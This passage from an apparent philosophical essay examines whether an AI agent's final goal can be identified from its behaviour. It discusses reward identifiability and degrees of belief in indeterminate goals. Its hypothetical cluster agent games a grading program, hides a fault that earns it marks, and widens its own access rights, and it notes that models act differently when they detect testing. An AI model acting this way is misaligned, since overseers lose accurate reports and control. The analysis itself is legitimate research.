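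R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the sum of discounted rewards along any course of action, all the Φ terms cancel except the starting state's, which the agent can't change. Every course of action therefore gains or loses the same amount.

For example, suppose the cluster agent gets a reward of 10 for each job it delivers and nothing else, with γ = 0.9. A job runs for one step, after which the agent either delivers it or puts it back in the queue. Starting a job and delivering it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and starting it and putting it back is worth 0. If Φ is 5 for a running job and 0 otherwise, the new reward is 4.5 for starting a job, 5 for delivering it and −5 for putting it back. Starting and delivering is then worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and starting and putting back is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as before.

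If we represent a final goal by a utility function over whole outcomes, the agents with the first and second reward functions have the same final goal, because they rank all outcomes alike. The two functions differ only in when they give reward. The second makes it look as if the agent values starting jobs for its own sake, whereas on the first it starts them only in order to finish them, so the difference can look like one between a final and an instrumental goal.

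Cao and colleagues consider agents that choose partly at random, with better actions more likely, and count how much of the reward stays hidden from an observer. With four states and three actions, the reward function consists of twelve numbers. Watching the agent for ever reveals the probability of each action in each state. The three probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the observer learns eight independent numbers and four remain free. These four are the values of the states, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. If the observer also knew the policy under a second discount factor, that would determine the reward, except for a constant. For example, with γ = 0.5, starting a job that the agent will have to put back is still worth nothing on the first reward function, but it is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 on the second. Without extra information of this kind,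 a better algorithm would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure "a fact about the model", and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones.

### Ties that more data would break

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward functions each kind of evidence cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data. The behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally shows which options it prefers but not by how much, so it cannot reveal a change of reward that leaves the same actions best. The behaviour of an agent that makes random mistakes reveals more, provided that the agent makes larger mistakes less often. In the usual model, the probability of an action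 is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how reliable the agent is. If β = 1 and the agent picks one of two options 88% of the time, that option is worth about two units more than the other.

Yet even when an agent is noisy and its β is known, several goals can still fit its behaviour for two reasons. One is potential shaping, and the other is that an action can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a job sent to an old machine finishes nine times in ten and crashes once in ten. An agent that gets 10 for a finished job and nothing for a crash values the old machine at 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that gets nothing for a finished job and 90 for a crash also values it at 9, since 0.1 × 90 = 9. If both value a slower, safer machine at 8, both send the job to the old one. Then the old machine deteriorates until it crashes half the time. The first agent now values it at 5 and switches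 to the safer machine. The second, which is rewarded for crashes, values it at 45 and keeps using it.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the odds of an action's outcomes differ between training and a new environment. Then, whatever values we choose for the new environment, some reward function assigns them there and also fits everything the agent did in training. They note that this result depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, address the same problem, that rewards which explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies elsewhere, by using a centroid, a kind of average, of the rewards that fit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds uncertainty about how the agent thinks the world works,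 and tries to establish which actions are still possible for it given what observers know.

In these results, "unlimited data" means unlimited data about one environment. An observer who sees what the agent does when the old machine starts crashing can tell the two rewards apart. Similarly, a psychologist who can't tell from one maze what a mouse wants can build another. Amin and Singh use the term "experimental unidentifiability" for ties that observing another environment can break. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead to states needs only a few well-chosen environments to break every such tie. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observers who have seen an agent in suitably different environments can sometimes predict its behaviour in new ones without fully identifying its reward.

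After all these experiments, Amin and Singh's observer still can't tell the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states from (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because subtracting 1 from each entry in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. She also can't rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity representational and say that rewards which lead to the same behaviour in every environment "are not really 'different' reward functions". Counting an agent's rewards in cents instead of dollars, for example, doesn't change how it acts. So if an agent acts optimally and its rewards depend only on the state it reaches, two goals that differ in more than their scale and zero point will lead to different acts in some environment.

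If two candidate goals are tied only because nobody has looked at what the agent does in other situations, its goal is uncertain, not indeterminate. There is a fact about what it would do if the old machine began to crash, and that fact favours one candidate over the other. Sometimes we can't discover such facts. Some language models recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited set of tests may then fail to single out the model's objective, because the usual results depend on the assumption that being observed doesn't change an agent's policy. But there is still a fact about what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it, so its goal may be determinate even if no test ever reveals it. A goal is indeterminate only if the candidates remain tied given everything the system would do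 in any situation, its inner workings and its history.

### A reward and a planning method

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were thinking of people, who have dozens of known biases, but their argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and irrationality. The observer then sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward produce together.

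In the simplest case, the cluster agent finds a crashed machine and can either restart it or leave it down. It always restarts the machine. Here are three explanations, with invented rewards.

| Explanation | Reward for restarting | Reward for leaving it down | Planning method | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants machines up | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Restarts |
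| Perfectly anti-rational, wants machines down | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Restarts |
| Habit, wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Restarts whatever the rewards are | Restarts |

If R is the reward in the first row, the reward in the second row is −R. An anti-rational agent that wants machines down chooses the option it ranks worst, which is to restart them. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because an agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R make the same choices in every environment. The third explanation works with any reward, since a planner that ignores rewards can produce any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without some assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

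Preferring simple goals ruled out the goal of erasing every job after 2030, but it doesn't rule out these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Turning the first row of the table into the second takes only two extra minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. The third row is simpler still. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate the agent's behaviour, and the third contains little beyond that. A realistic account of a person has to include far more, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore lead us to an explanation in which people want nothing.

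They prove the claims about the contrived explanations for programming languages that handle certain basic operations easily. They conjecture that the realistic explanation is much longer, and support this with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. They also argue that measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Simplicity can still be useful once we have fixed the planner. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes a particular kind of planner, then chooses among the rewards that fit by preferring simple ones, such as those with few nonzero entries.

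People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour is, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. Lewis's requirement that a person's desires should make his movements rational is such an assumption, and it rules out the second row. Engineers make a similar one without noticing. A route planner that scores each route by its total length and picks the lowest score is picking the worst-scoring option, but we treat the scores as costs and don't conclude that the planner wants long routes and is bad at finding them. If an assumption like this is part of what it means to have a goal, the anti-rational explanation is inadmissible even though it fits all the behaviour, so it doesn't make the agent's goal indeterminate.

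Milder irrationality is harder to dismiss. If the cluster agent sometimes neglects one job to polish another that the grading program is about to mark, it may care a little about marks. Or it may care only about finished jobs but have a weakness for whatever is about to be graded, as someone on a diet may have a weakness for cake. The first explanation makes its desires more complicated and the second makes its planning worse. A rule that we should interpret agents as rational doesn't specify how much of one we should accept to avoid the other.

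An agent's inner workings can sometimes show which goal it has when several fit its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She has to call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above one half, or that it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when this is below one half. Either finding would tell us what she wanted. But we could read the procedure this way only if we already knew that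 the quantity it calculates stands for her chance of winning, and what makes an inner state stand for one thing and not another is just as contested for AI systems.

### Whether a tie can change a prediction

Suppose that a tie does survive all the facts, so that G1 and G2 are both admissible for the cluster agent. Each comes with an account of the agent's beliefs and planning, so each implies something about what the agent would do in any situation. If they imply the same act in every possible situation, like the first two rows of the table, a forecaster who adopts G1 and one who adopts G2 will always make the same forecasts. The tie might matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether a crash would be good or bad for the agent, but it can't change a prediction of the agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues similarly treat ambiguity in a learned reward as harmless if all the rewards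 that fit lead to the same result in their intended use. When several agents interact and recovering the exact reward may be impossible, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) instead aims for a reward that approximately preserves how the agents respond to one another.

Alternatively, G1 and G2 make different predictions about at least one situation. Suppose the agent finds a fault in the grading program that is earning it extra marks. G1 implies that it will report the fault, since reporting makes it easier to finish jobs properly, and G2 implies that it will keep quiet. If it would report the fault, that counts against G2, and if it would keep quiet, that counts against G1, even if no one ever learns which it would do. Two goals that otherwise fit perfectly could both remain candidates only if there were no fact about what the agent would do.

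It is hard to see how there could be no fact about what a finished computer program would do in a given situation. Given the same weights, input and random numbers, it produces the same output, apart from small variations in how the hardware does its arithmetic. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request may lead to different acts on different days, but there is still a fact about the probabilities. If the agent would report the fault in seven runs out of ten, that is a settled disposition. A question can lack an answer when it leaves the situation vague. Nothing settles what the agent would do "if it were much more powerful", because it could be made more powerful in many ways and might act differently after each. The question has an answer once someone specifies which way they mean.

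Anyone who thinks an indeterminate goal makes a finished system unpredictable in some special way faces a dilemma. If the candidate goals all imply the same dispositions, the tie between them makes no difference to what the system does. If they differ on one, either the system's actual disposition breaks the tie or that disposition is itself unsettled, which seems to happen only when the question is vague. Two ways out of the dilemma deserve a closer look.

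Two goals can fit an agent's behaviour equally well even if neither fits perfectly. A goal can be the best description of an agent that sometimes acts against it, and which acts count as mistakes can depend on the goal. Suppose G1 and G2 imply the same act in 180 of 200 situations, and the agent does what both imply. In the other 20 they imply different acts, and the agent does what G1 implies in 10 and what G2 implies in 10. Each goal then correctly predicts 190 of the 200 acts, even though it is settled what the agent would do in every situation. So a disposition that conflicts with one goal need not rule that goal out, since just as many may conflict with its rival.

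This breaks the dilemma as stated, because both goals remain admissible and they imply different behaviour. But it doesn't make the behaviour itself indeterminate. In each of the 20 situations there is a fact about what the agent would do, and an engineer who doesn't know it is uncertain in the ordinary way. She does lose a method of finding out. If the goal were merely uncertain, she could discover it and work out the answer. Here no discovery about the goal will show her what the agent does in those 20 cases, so she has to study the cases themselves. The mistakes may have a pattern, such as following marks only just before a grading, and then a longer description of the goal would fit all 200. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a related idea to the rewards that developers use to train language models. Its method focuses on failures to narrow down which rewards fit, and the paper reports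 provable gains from this.

Two goals could also fit all of an agent's present dispositions equally well but predict different behaviour after further training, with no present fact to decide between them. Many predictions about AI concern systems that don't exist yet or that will be trained further. If the company is going to train the cluster agent on another ten thousand jobs, its present weights may not settle whether it will report faults afterwards. That may depend on the order of the jobs, or on a grading method the engineers haven't chosen yet. Agents that keep learning while they work are always in this position.

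When training has yet to settle which goal an agent will have, a forecaster can use probabilities as she would for the weather or a coin toss. The engineers could train a hundred copies of the agent, with the jobs in a different order each time, and count how many keep quiet about the fault. If 30 do, 0.3 is a sensible probability that the next copy will, and that copy's dispositions will be as settled as those of any other finished program. If the outcome depends on which grading method the engineers choose, the forecaster needs probabilities for their choice. Either way, she is predicting what training will produce, and she doesn't have to suppose that the agent already has one of the two goals. The same applies when nothing settles in advance which of several admissible goals will guide a particular act. A random draw, a detail of the situation or a week of further training will settle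 it by the time the agent acts. This is the resolution of the goal, and the probability that it will go one way is the probability of an event that will either happen or not.

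## Degrees of belief in claims that have no settled truth

The engineer's credence of 0.6 was not a forecast of which goal would guide some later act. It was a credence in the statement "its final goal is G1" as it stands today, and it assumed that exactly one of her three candidates was the cluster agent's goal. Suppose that, after a first look inside the agent's network, she doubts this, and thinks it as likely as not that nothing settles which goal it has. She now assigns:

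- 0.30 to G1 being determinately the goal
- 0.15 to G2 being determinately the goal
- 0.05 to G3 being determinately the goal
- 0.50 to its being indeterminate among all three.

If she learned that one of the candidates was determinately the goal, she would go back to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are her current credences divided by the 0.50 she gives to there being a fact, so 0.30 becomes 0.6. It is less clear what the 0.50 she gives to there being no fact should add to her credence in G1. Williams found little consensus among philosophers about what attitude to take to a claim known to be indeterminate. Here are four things she might do.

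| What she does with the 0.50 | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits it in the proportions 6 : 3 : 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Adds it to none of the goals | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Adds it all to one goal, leaving open which | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Splits it by how nearly true each claim is (say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The answers would differ even more if she became certain that nothing settles the matter. Her credences would then be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the first row, zero for every goal on the second, anywhere from 0 to 1 on the third, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the fourth.

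### Hidden facts and ordinary credences

For an epistemicist such as Timothy Williamson, who treats borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance, the engineer's 0.50 is her probability that the agent's goal is impossible to discover. She can still have ordinary credences about what that goal is, as a historian can think that a lost letter was probably a love letter. She doesn't have to split the 0.50 in the same proportions as the other half of her credence. If her evidence about undiscoverable goals favoured none of the three, she would add a sixth to each, and her credences would be about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22.

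The argument for hidden facts starts from the premise that the agent's final goal either is G1 or isn't. If it is, then it is determinately G1. If it isn't, then it is determinately not G1. So there is a determinate fact either way. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, accepts the premise but denies both conditionals. He thinks "it is determinately G1" is a stronger claim than "it is G1", so we can't freely infer the first from the second.

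Field thinks epistemicism is "beyond belief" and blurs a distinction that science needs, between facts we can't discover and questions with no fact to discover. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter. Some epistemicists answer that ignorance in borderline cases is special, because finding out is conceptually impossible, not just physically impossible. Field replies that anyone who believes there is a determinate fact about whether the agent wants G1 has to treat our failure to detect it as a limitation of our faculties, like being unable to hear very high notes.

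Giving up epistemicism doesn't by itself avoid unknowable boundaries, though. MacFarlane (2019) points out in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that many of its non-classical rivals are committed to them too. For example, a theory on which claims can be partly true may still need an exact point at which "this man is tall" stops being completely true. MacFarlane thinks one can resist epistemicism, but only with both an argument that vague words can't impose such boundaries and a theory of meaning that does without them.

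### Ordinary credences and shared standards

An engineer who knew every precise fact about the agent, including its weights, its training and what it would do in any situation, might still feel unsure whether its goal was G1. Spencer (2022) sets out an argument that begins with this kind of uncertainty. If "its goal is G1" just restated some precise fact, the engineer would already be certain whether it was true. Since she isn't, the vague claim must be separate from the precise facts, and she can have a separate credence in it.

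Andrew Bacon accepts such vague claims and lets people have ordinary credences in them. Like the epistemicists, he keeps classical logic and holds that every claim is true or false, but he doesn't treat the truth of a vague claim as one more undiscovered fact. In *Vagueness and Uncertainty* (2018), he rejects the view that having a credence in a vague claim consists entirely in how one's credences in precise claims are distributed, but he keeps a consequence of it, which he calls Rational Supervenience. Once we fix all the precise facts, every rational person who understands the concepts involved must have the same credence in each vague claim. So if two rational engineers disagree about whether the agent's goal is G1, they must also disagree about something precise, such as what the agent would do if the grading program broke. A companion principle makes it irrational to care which vague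 claim is true when all the precise facts are the same.

An epistemicist has no reason to accept either principle, since two people can rationally disagree about a hidden fact and can care about it. Bacon, by contrast, can explain why it would be pointless for the engineers to keep arguing once they agreed about everything the agent would do. But his explanation implies that if one engineer knows all the precise facts and has a credence of 0.60 in G1, and another knows the same facts and has a credence of 0.55, at least one of them is irrational or confused about what a goal is. It is hard to believe that the concept of a goal is so exact. A defender could say that Rational Supervenience describes ideal thinkers, and that real people share the concept if their credences are close. That is plausible, but it gives up the claim that rational disagreement is impossible.

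### Credences that leave a gap

Field's account starts from the idea that it is misguided to speculate about a question with no determinate answer. Dietz, one of his critics, restates the puzzle by saying that if it is indefinite whether Alfred is bald, there seems to be no point in thinking about whether he is.

One of Field's examples is much like the case of the cluster agent. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight. Nearly everything they called "heavier" was on the surface of the earth, where mass and weight go together almost perfectly. But a rock on the moon can have more mass than a certain rock on earth and still weigh less. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the moon rock was heavier in their sense. If it both had more mass and weighed more, it would determinately be heavier. Similarly, if finished jobs always earned good marks in training, there may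 be nothing to settle whether the agent's goal is G1 or G2.

Field proposes that a person's credence in a claim A should equal the probability that A is determinately true:

Q(A) = P(DA).

Here Q gives the engineer's actual credences, and P is an ordinary probability function used only to calculate them. Her credence in G1 is therefore 0.30. Her credence that the goal is not G1 is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, the probability that it is determinately one of the others. These add up to 0.50 instead of 1, and the missing 0.50 is the probability she gives to indeterminacy. She is still certain that the goal is either G1 or not G1, because that is determinately true in every case. So her credence in "either A or B" can exceed the sum of her credences in A and B, even when A and B can't both be true.

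Her credence in "G1 is determinately the goal" is also 0.30, even though this is a stronger claim than "G1 is the goal". She differs in how strongly she disbelieves the two claims. Her credence that G1 is *not* determinately the goal is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.70 (assuming that the cases she regards as indeterminate are clearly indeterminate), while her credence that G1 is not the goal is 0.20.

Field uses an example from mathematics to show that a gap can affect what people do. The usual axioms of set theory don't settle which infinite size the set of real numbers has. A mathematician whose credences that it has a given size and that it doesn't add up to 1 may ask which is true and look for evidence. One whose credences leave a gap will think talk of evidence is misguided and each possibility is worth developing. Similarly, an engineer who is sure there is a fact about which goal an agent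 really has might order more scans of the network to discover it. One who is sure there isn't would stop looking and work out what follows from each description.

The best-known objection to credences like these is that someone who holds them can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that a credence of 0.30 in G1 means that she considers 30 cents a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a bet that pays a dollar if the goal is G1. She will then sell bets on G1, G2 and G3 for 30, 15 and 5 cents, taking in 50 cents. But she is certain that one of the three is the goal, so she is certain that she will have to pay out a dollar. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take openness to one as a sign of irrational credences.

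But the engineer can't know what a bet is worth until she knows what happens to it if nothing settles the goal. If bets pay only when a goal is determinately the right one, she keeps all the money in the indeterminate case. She is then equally likely to lose 50 cents or gain 50, so Field's numbers are fair prices. If the bookmaker cancels the bets and returns the stakes, her fair price for a bet on G1 is 60 cents, since only the cases in which there is a fact about the goal now matter. If a committee rules on the matter, the fair price depends on how likely the committee is to choose G1. She can give all three prices without changing her mind about the agent, so we can't infer a single credence in "its goal is G1" from her bets.

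She could also refuse to buy and sell at the same price. Field mentions that one could represent an attitude to a claim by an interval, running from her credence in it to 1 minus her credence in its negation. For G1 this interval is 0.30 to 0.80. If she pays at most 30 cents for a bet on G1 and sells one for no less than 80, and treats the other goals in the same way, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. (She would sell one bet on each goal for at least 80 + 65 + 55 cents, or two dollars.)

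Few philosophers fully accept Field's view, because it seems strange to reject every option while insisting that one of them is right. If the engineer is certain that the matter is indeterminate, she has credence 0 in each of the three goals but credence 1 that one of them is the agent's goal. Field's defence is that credence 0 in G1 normally comes with credence 1 that the goal isn't G1, but here the engineer also has credence 0 that it isn't G1. She neither believes nor disbelieves that the goal is G1, whereas she would deny it if she had found the agent sabotaging its own jobs.

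### Sets of credences

Another approach keeps ordinary credences but gives the engineer several sets of them at once, one for each admissible way of settling the matter. On the settling that makes G1 the goal in the indeterminate case, the whole 0.50 goes to G1, and on the others it goes to G2 or G3. This gives three credence functions:

- 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for G1, G2 and G3
- 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05
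- 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55.

Each adds up to 1, and Williams proposes that all of them together represent her state of mind. The range of 0.30 to 0.80 for G1 is therefore slightly misleading, because on his account her credence takes only those two values. Philosophers who use sets of credences to represent thin evidence usually include every value in between. Williams thinks that would be ad hoc here, since no way of settling the goal makes the credence 0.55.

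Knowing that a claim is indeterminate doesn't always produce a spread of credences. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails", so nothing settles whether a coin that has landed heads has landed hails. But before someone tosses a fair coin, your credence that it will land hails should be exactly one half, because it is one half on either meaning.

Adam Elga has argued that credences must have precise values. Suppose someone offers the engineer two bets, one right after the other. The first wins her $15 if the goal is G1 and loses her $10 if it isn't. The second wins her $15 if the goal isn't G1 and loses her $10 if it is. Together they earn her $5 however the matter is settled. On a credence of 0.80, the first bet is worth 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = $10 and the second is worth −$5. On a credence of 0.30, the first is worth −$2.50 and the second $7.50.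 Each bet is therefore worth taking on one of her credences and not on the other. If that allows her to refuse either bet, it seems to allow her to refuse both and give up a certain $5.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that one can evade Elga's argument by treating an imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. The engineer then has one credence in G1 rather than many, but nothing settles exactly which. Any precise credence above 0.4 favours the first bet and any below 0.6 favours the second, so every precise credence favours at least one. She therefore determinately shouldn't refuse both, although it may be indeterminate which she should take. Susanna Rinard also holds that a person's credence in a borderline claim is indeterminate, so one can say only that it lies in a certain range.

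The lowest credences on the set-valued view are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the same as Field's, and the ranges match his intervals. Despite this match, Field uses a coin example to show that thin evidence usually wouldn't produce the same gaps as indeterminacy. Let A be the claim that a fair coin will land heads, and let C be the claim that the company will replace the grading program next year. The engineer has so little evidence about C that her credence in it is only somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. Let B be the claim that A and C are both true or both false. Her credence in A is 0.5, and so is her credence in B, whatever her credence in C. But her credence that A and B are both true may be as low as 0.1, and her credence that at least one of them is true may be as low as 0.7. Field's rule doesn't allow this combination, because it requires a credence of at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 that at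 least one of them is true. So doubt about what the facts are and doubt about whether there is a fact can affect a person's credences differently, even when both produce gaps.

### Partial truth as a weight

Some philosophers think that a borderline claim can be true to a degree, and that we should use this degree to divide the engineer's 0.50. If "its goal is G1" is half true in the indeterminate case, G1 gets half of the 0.50, and her credence in it becomes 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

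Williams describes one way to find the degree, which is to count the admissible ways of settling the matter and take the share on which the claim is true. These degrees behave like probabilities, and for the three goals they add up to 1 because each way of settling the matter makes exactly one of them the goal. In fuzzy logic, by contrast, "A or B" is usually only as true as the truer of its parts. If the three claims were true to degrees 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "one of them is its goal" would be only half true, although it is determinate that a system with an indeterminate goal has one of the three.

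The philosopher Stephen Schiffer gives an example that supports fuzzy logic. Suppose Harry is a borderline case of being bald, of being tall and of being funny. If we half believe each of these claims, it seems that we should also half believe that he is all three. But if the claims are independent, ordinary probability gives ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. Someone who sets degrees of belief by counting the ways of settling the claims can reply that 1/8 is reasonable, since Harry lacks at least one of the qualities in seven of the eight ways of drawing the line for each.

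A harder problem is where the weights come from. The two descriptions of the agent's goal tied when we subtracted three points for every word, and a higher penalty favours the shorter one. If reasonable penalties run from two points per word to seven, the shorter description wins on four fifths of the range, which suggests that it is true to degree 0.8. But we could just as well measure the penalty in words per point. Reasonable values then run from 1/7 to 1/2, and the shorter description wins on only 53% of the range. Nothing about the agent makes either measure the right one. A degree theorist can accept that the weights are themselves vague and give a range for them, but then the engineer again has a set of credences instead of a single number.

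Partial truth and ordinary uncertainty may also need separate numbers. Nicholas J. J. Smith argues for combining them into one overall degree of belief. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues against this with an example in which two rational people have identical preferences and the same overall degree of belief but make different decisions. This might happen with the cluster agent. One engineer is certain that there is a fact about the agent's goal and thinks the goal is 60% likely to be G1. Another is certain that there is no such fact and considers "its goal is G1" to be 0.6 true. The first may pay for an audit that would reveal the goal, while the second has no reason to. Smith's defenders could reply that the engineers differ in other degrees of belief, such as whether an audit would report a definite answer. That reply works for the audit, but it implies that 0.6 alone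 doesn't describe either engineer's attitude to G1.

### Declining to answer without being ignorant

Cian Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that our reluctance to answer borderline questions does not come from ignorance. Suppose a woman can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If someone who can't see it asks whether it is at least 65% full, she should say "I don't know". If he asks whether it is pretty full, she won't want to say yes or no, but "I don't know" would mislead him, because he would conclude that she can't see the glass very well. It would be much better to say "It's about two-thirds full". An engineer with a complete file on an agent is in the same position when a manager asks whether the agent just wants to finish its jobs. "I don't know" would make him think that another month of tests might help. She would do better to tell him that the agent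 finishes its jobs, but that how it finishes them often depends on expected marks.

This conflicts with the view, accepted by almost everyone who writes about vagueness, that nobody can know an indeterminate matter. The goal either is or isn't G1, so if the engineer doesn't know that it is and doesn't know that it isn't, there is some truth she doesn't know. Dorr therefore rejects this view. He thinks it is indeterminate whether she knows that the goal is G1, and usually indeterminate whether she believes it. Many philosophers find that when they think something is indeterminate, they plainly don't believe it. Dorr says little in reply beyond asking them to look again. He mainly argues that the alternatives are worse, since anyone who accepts that the goal either is or isn't G1, and that nobody can know which, has accepted what most people find incredible in epistemicism.

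Dorr also has an explanation for why "its goal is G1, G2 or G3" can sound wrong even if it is true. Every star with a surface temperature between 3,000 and 5,000 kelvins is red or orange, and Arcturus is in that range, so it is red or orange. But someone who knows that Arcturus is a borderline case will be reluctant to say that it is red or orange, because the obvious next question is "Which?", and neither "red" nor "orange" nor "I don't know" would be a good answer.

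Dorr, unlike Field, thinks ordinary credences are enough to deal with vagueness. He imagines two explorers who can signal to each other only by hooting or yelping when they find a fruit tree. A hoot makes the listener somewhat more confident that the tree has a lot of fruit, and a yelp makes him somewhat less confident. The effect of each signal on his credences varies gradually with the number of fruit, with no sharp change between one number and the next. The signals are vague, although both explorers may reason perfectly and have ordinary credences about exactly how much fruit there is. "Its goal is G1" may work in the same way. A manager who hears it becomes more confident that the agent will report a fault in the grading program and leave its access rights alone, and he can have ordinary credences about both.

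On this picture, vagueness belongs to the language that engineers use with one another. But an engineer can think to herself that the agent basically wants marks, and her thought seems as vague as the spoken sentence would be. Dorr answers that a sentence in her head could be vague for the same reason as a spoken one. Having that sentence in her head would spread her credences smoothly over the precise possibilities, as hearing a colleague say it would.

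## Whether averaging over candidate goals is legitimate

A manager who hears "its goal is G1" comes away with a forecast of what the agent will do. The engineer made the same step with numbers when she put the probability that the cluster agent would widen its access rights at 0.4. If A is an act and G₁ to Gₙ are the candidate goals, her calculation was

P(A) = P(G₁) · P(A | G₁) + P(G₂) · P(A | G₂) + … + P(Gₙ) · P(A | Gₙ).

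Each term multiplies her credence in a goal by the probability of the act given that goal.

The formula is a theorem of probability theory, but it holds only if the candidates exclude one another and cover all the cases. A forecaster can rely on it only if something constrains her weights, because otherwise she could get almost any forecast by picking weights to suit. She also needs the act to depend on which goal is the agent's real one, because otherwise she learns nothing about the act by weighing the goals.

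### Averaging over an uncertain goal

G1, G2 and G3 are mutually exclusive as long as each describes the agent's whole final goal. (An agent that wants jobs and marks in fixed proportions has a fourth goal.) Covering all the cases is harder, since the engineer can list only the goals she has thought of. Suppose she reserves 0.15 for everything else, including the possibility that the agent has no goal, and shrinks her other credences in proportion to 0.51, 0.255 and 0.085. The listed goals then contribute 0.34 to the probability that the agent widens its access, and the total could be anything from 0.34 to 0.49. This difficulty is general. As *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out, researchers who measure goals from behaviour and researchers who probe a system's internals both assume that someone can enumerate the goals.

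If the agent's goal is merely uncertain, there is a fact about what it is, so the engineer's weights can be more or less accurate, even if she never finds out how accurate they are. Caie's *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* starts from the plausible idea that credences are better the closer they are, on average, to the truth. One common way to measure the distance is to add up the squared errors. If the agent's goal is G1, her credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 score 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, where 0 is perfect. If it is G3, they score 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.26.

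Even probabilities assigned without evidence make more sense if there is a fact about which goal an AI has. A forecaster who knows nothing about the goal may give each possibility equal probability, following the principle of indifference. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises an argument that compares how many possible AI goals are of one sort and how many are of another. Belrose, who co-wrote the essay, said in a later comment that if any such reasoning works, it is most plausible on "goal realism", roughly the view that a goal is a real thing inside a system and more than a pattern in its behaviour. The essay also argues against goal realism.

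The last requirement is the easiest to meet in this case. If the agent's planner searches for the plan with the highest expected marks, that explains why the agent widens its access rights. An agent whose planner searched for the plan that finishes the most jobs would leave those rights unchanged.

### Averaging when nothing settles the goal

Now suppose the goal is indeterminate. Each admissible way of settling it makes exactly one candidate the goal, so if we keep classical logic, the candidates still exclude one another and cover all the cases. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, notes that standard probability theory is tied to that logic. For instance, it gives every classical tautology a probability of 1. The credences that Field would give the engineer (0.30, 0.15 and 0.05) show how averaging fails when credences don't follow the standard theory. Averaging gives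 a probability of 0.20 that the agent widens its access and 0.30 that it doesn't, although it will certainly do one or the other. To complete the first figure, she would have to add 0.50 times the probability that the agent widens its access if nothing settles its goal, and she can't get that probability from her credences in the goals.

The weights are harder to defend. Suppose the engineer has learned every precise fact, and G1 and G2 are both still admissible. On Williams's account, her credence in G1 should be 1 on one way of settling the matter and 0 on the other, so a credence of 0.5 is wrong on both. Someone guessing about a coin under a cup is also sure to be off by a half, but she can defend 0.5 as the best she can do without looking. The engineer can't defend it that way, because she has no precise facts left to learn. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, argued that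 philosophers who keep classical logic and deny that indeterminacy is ignorance of sharp boundaries should expect their view to have distinctive consequences for both thought and action.

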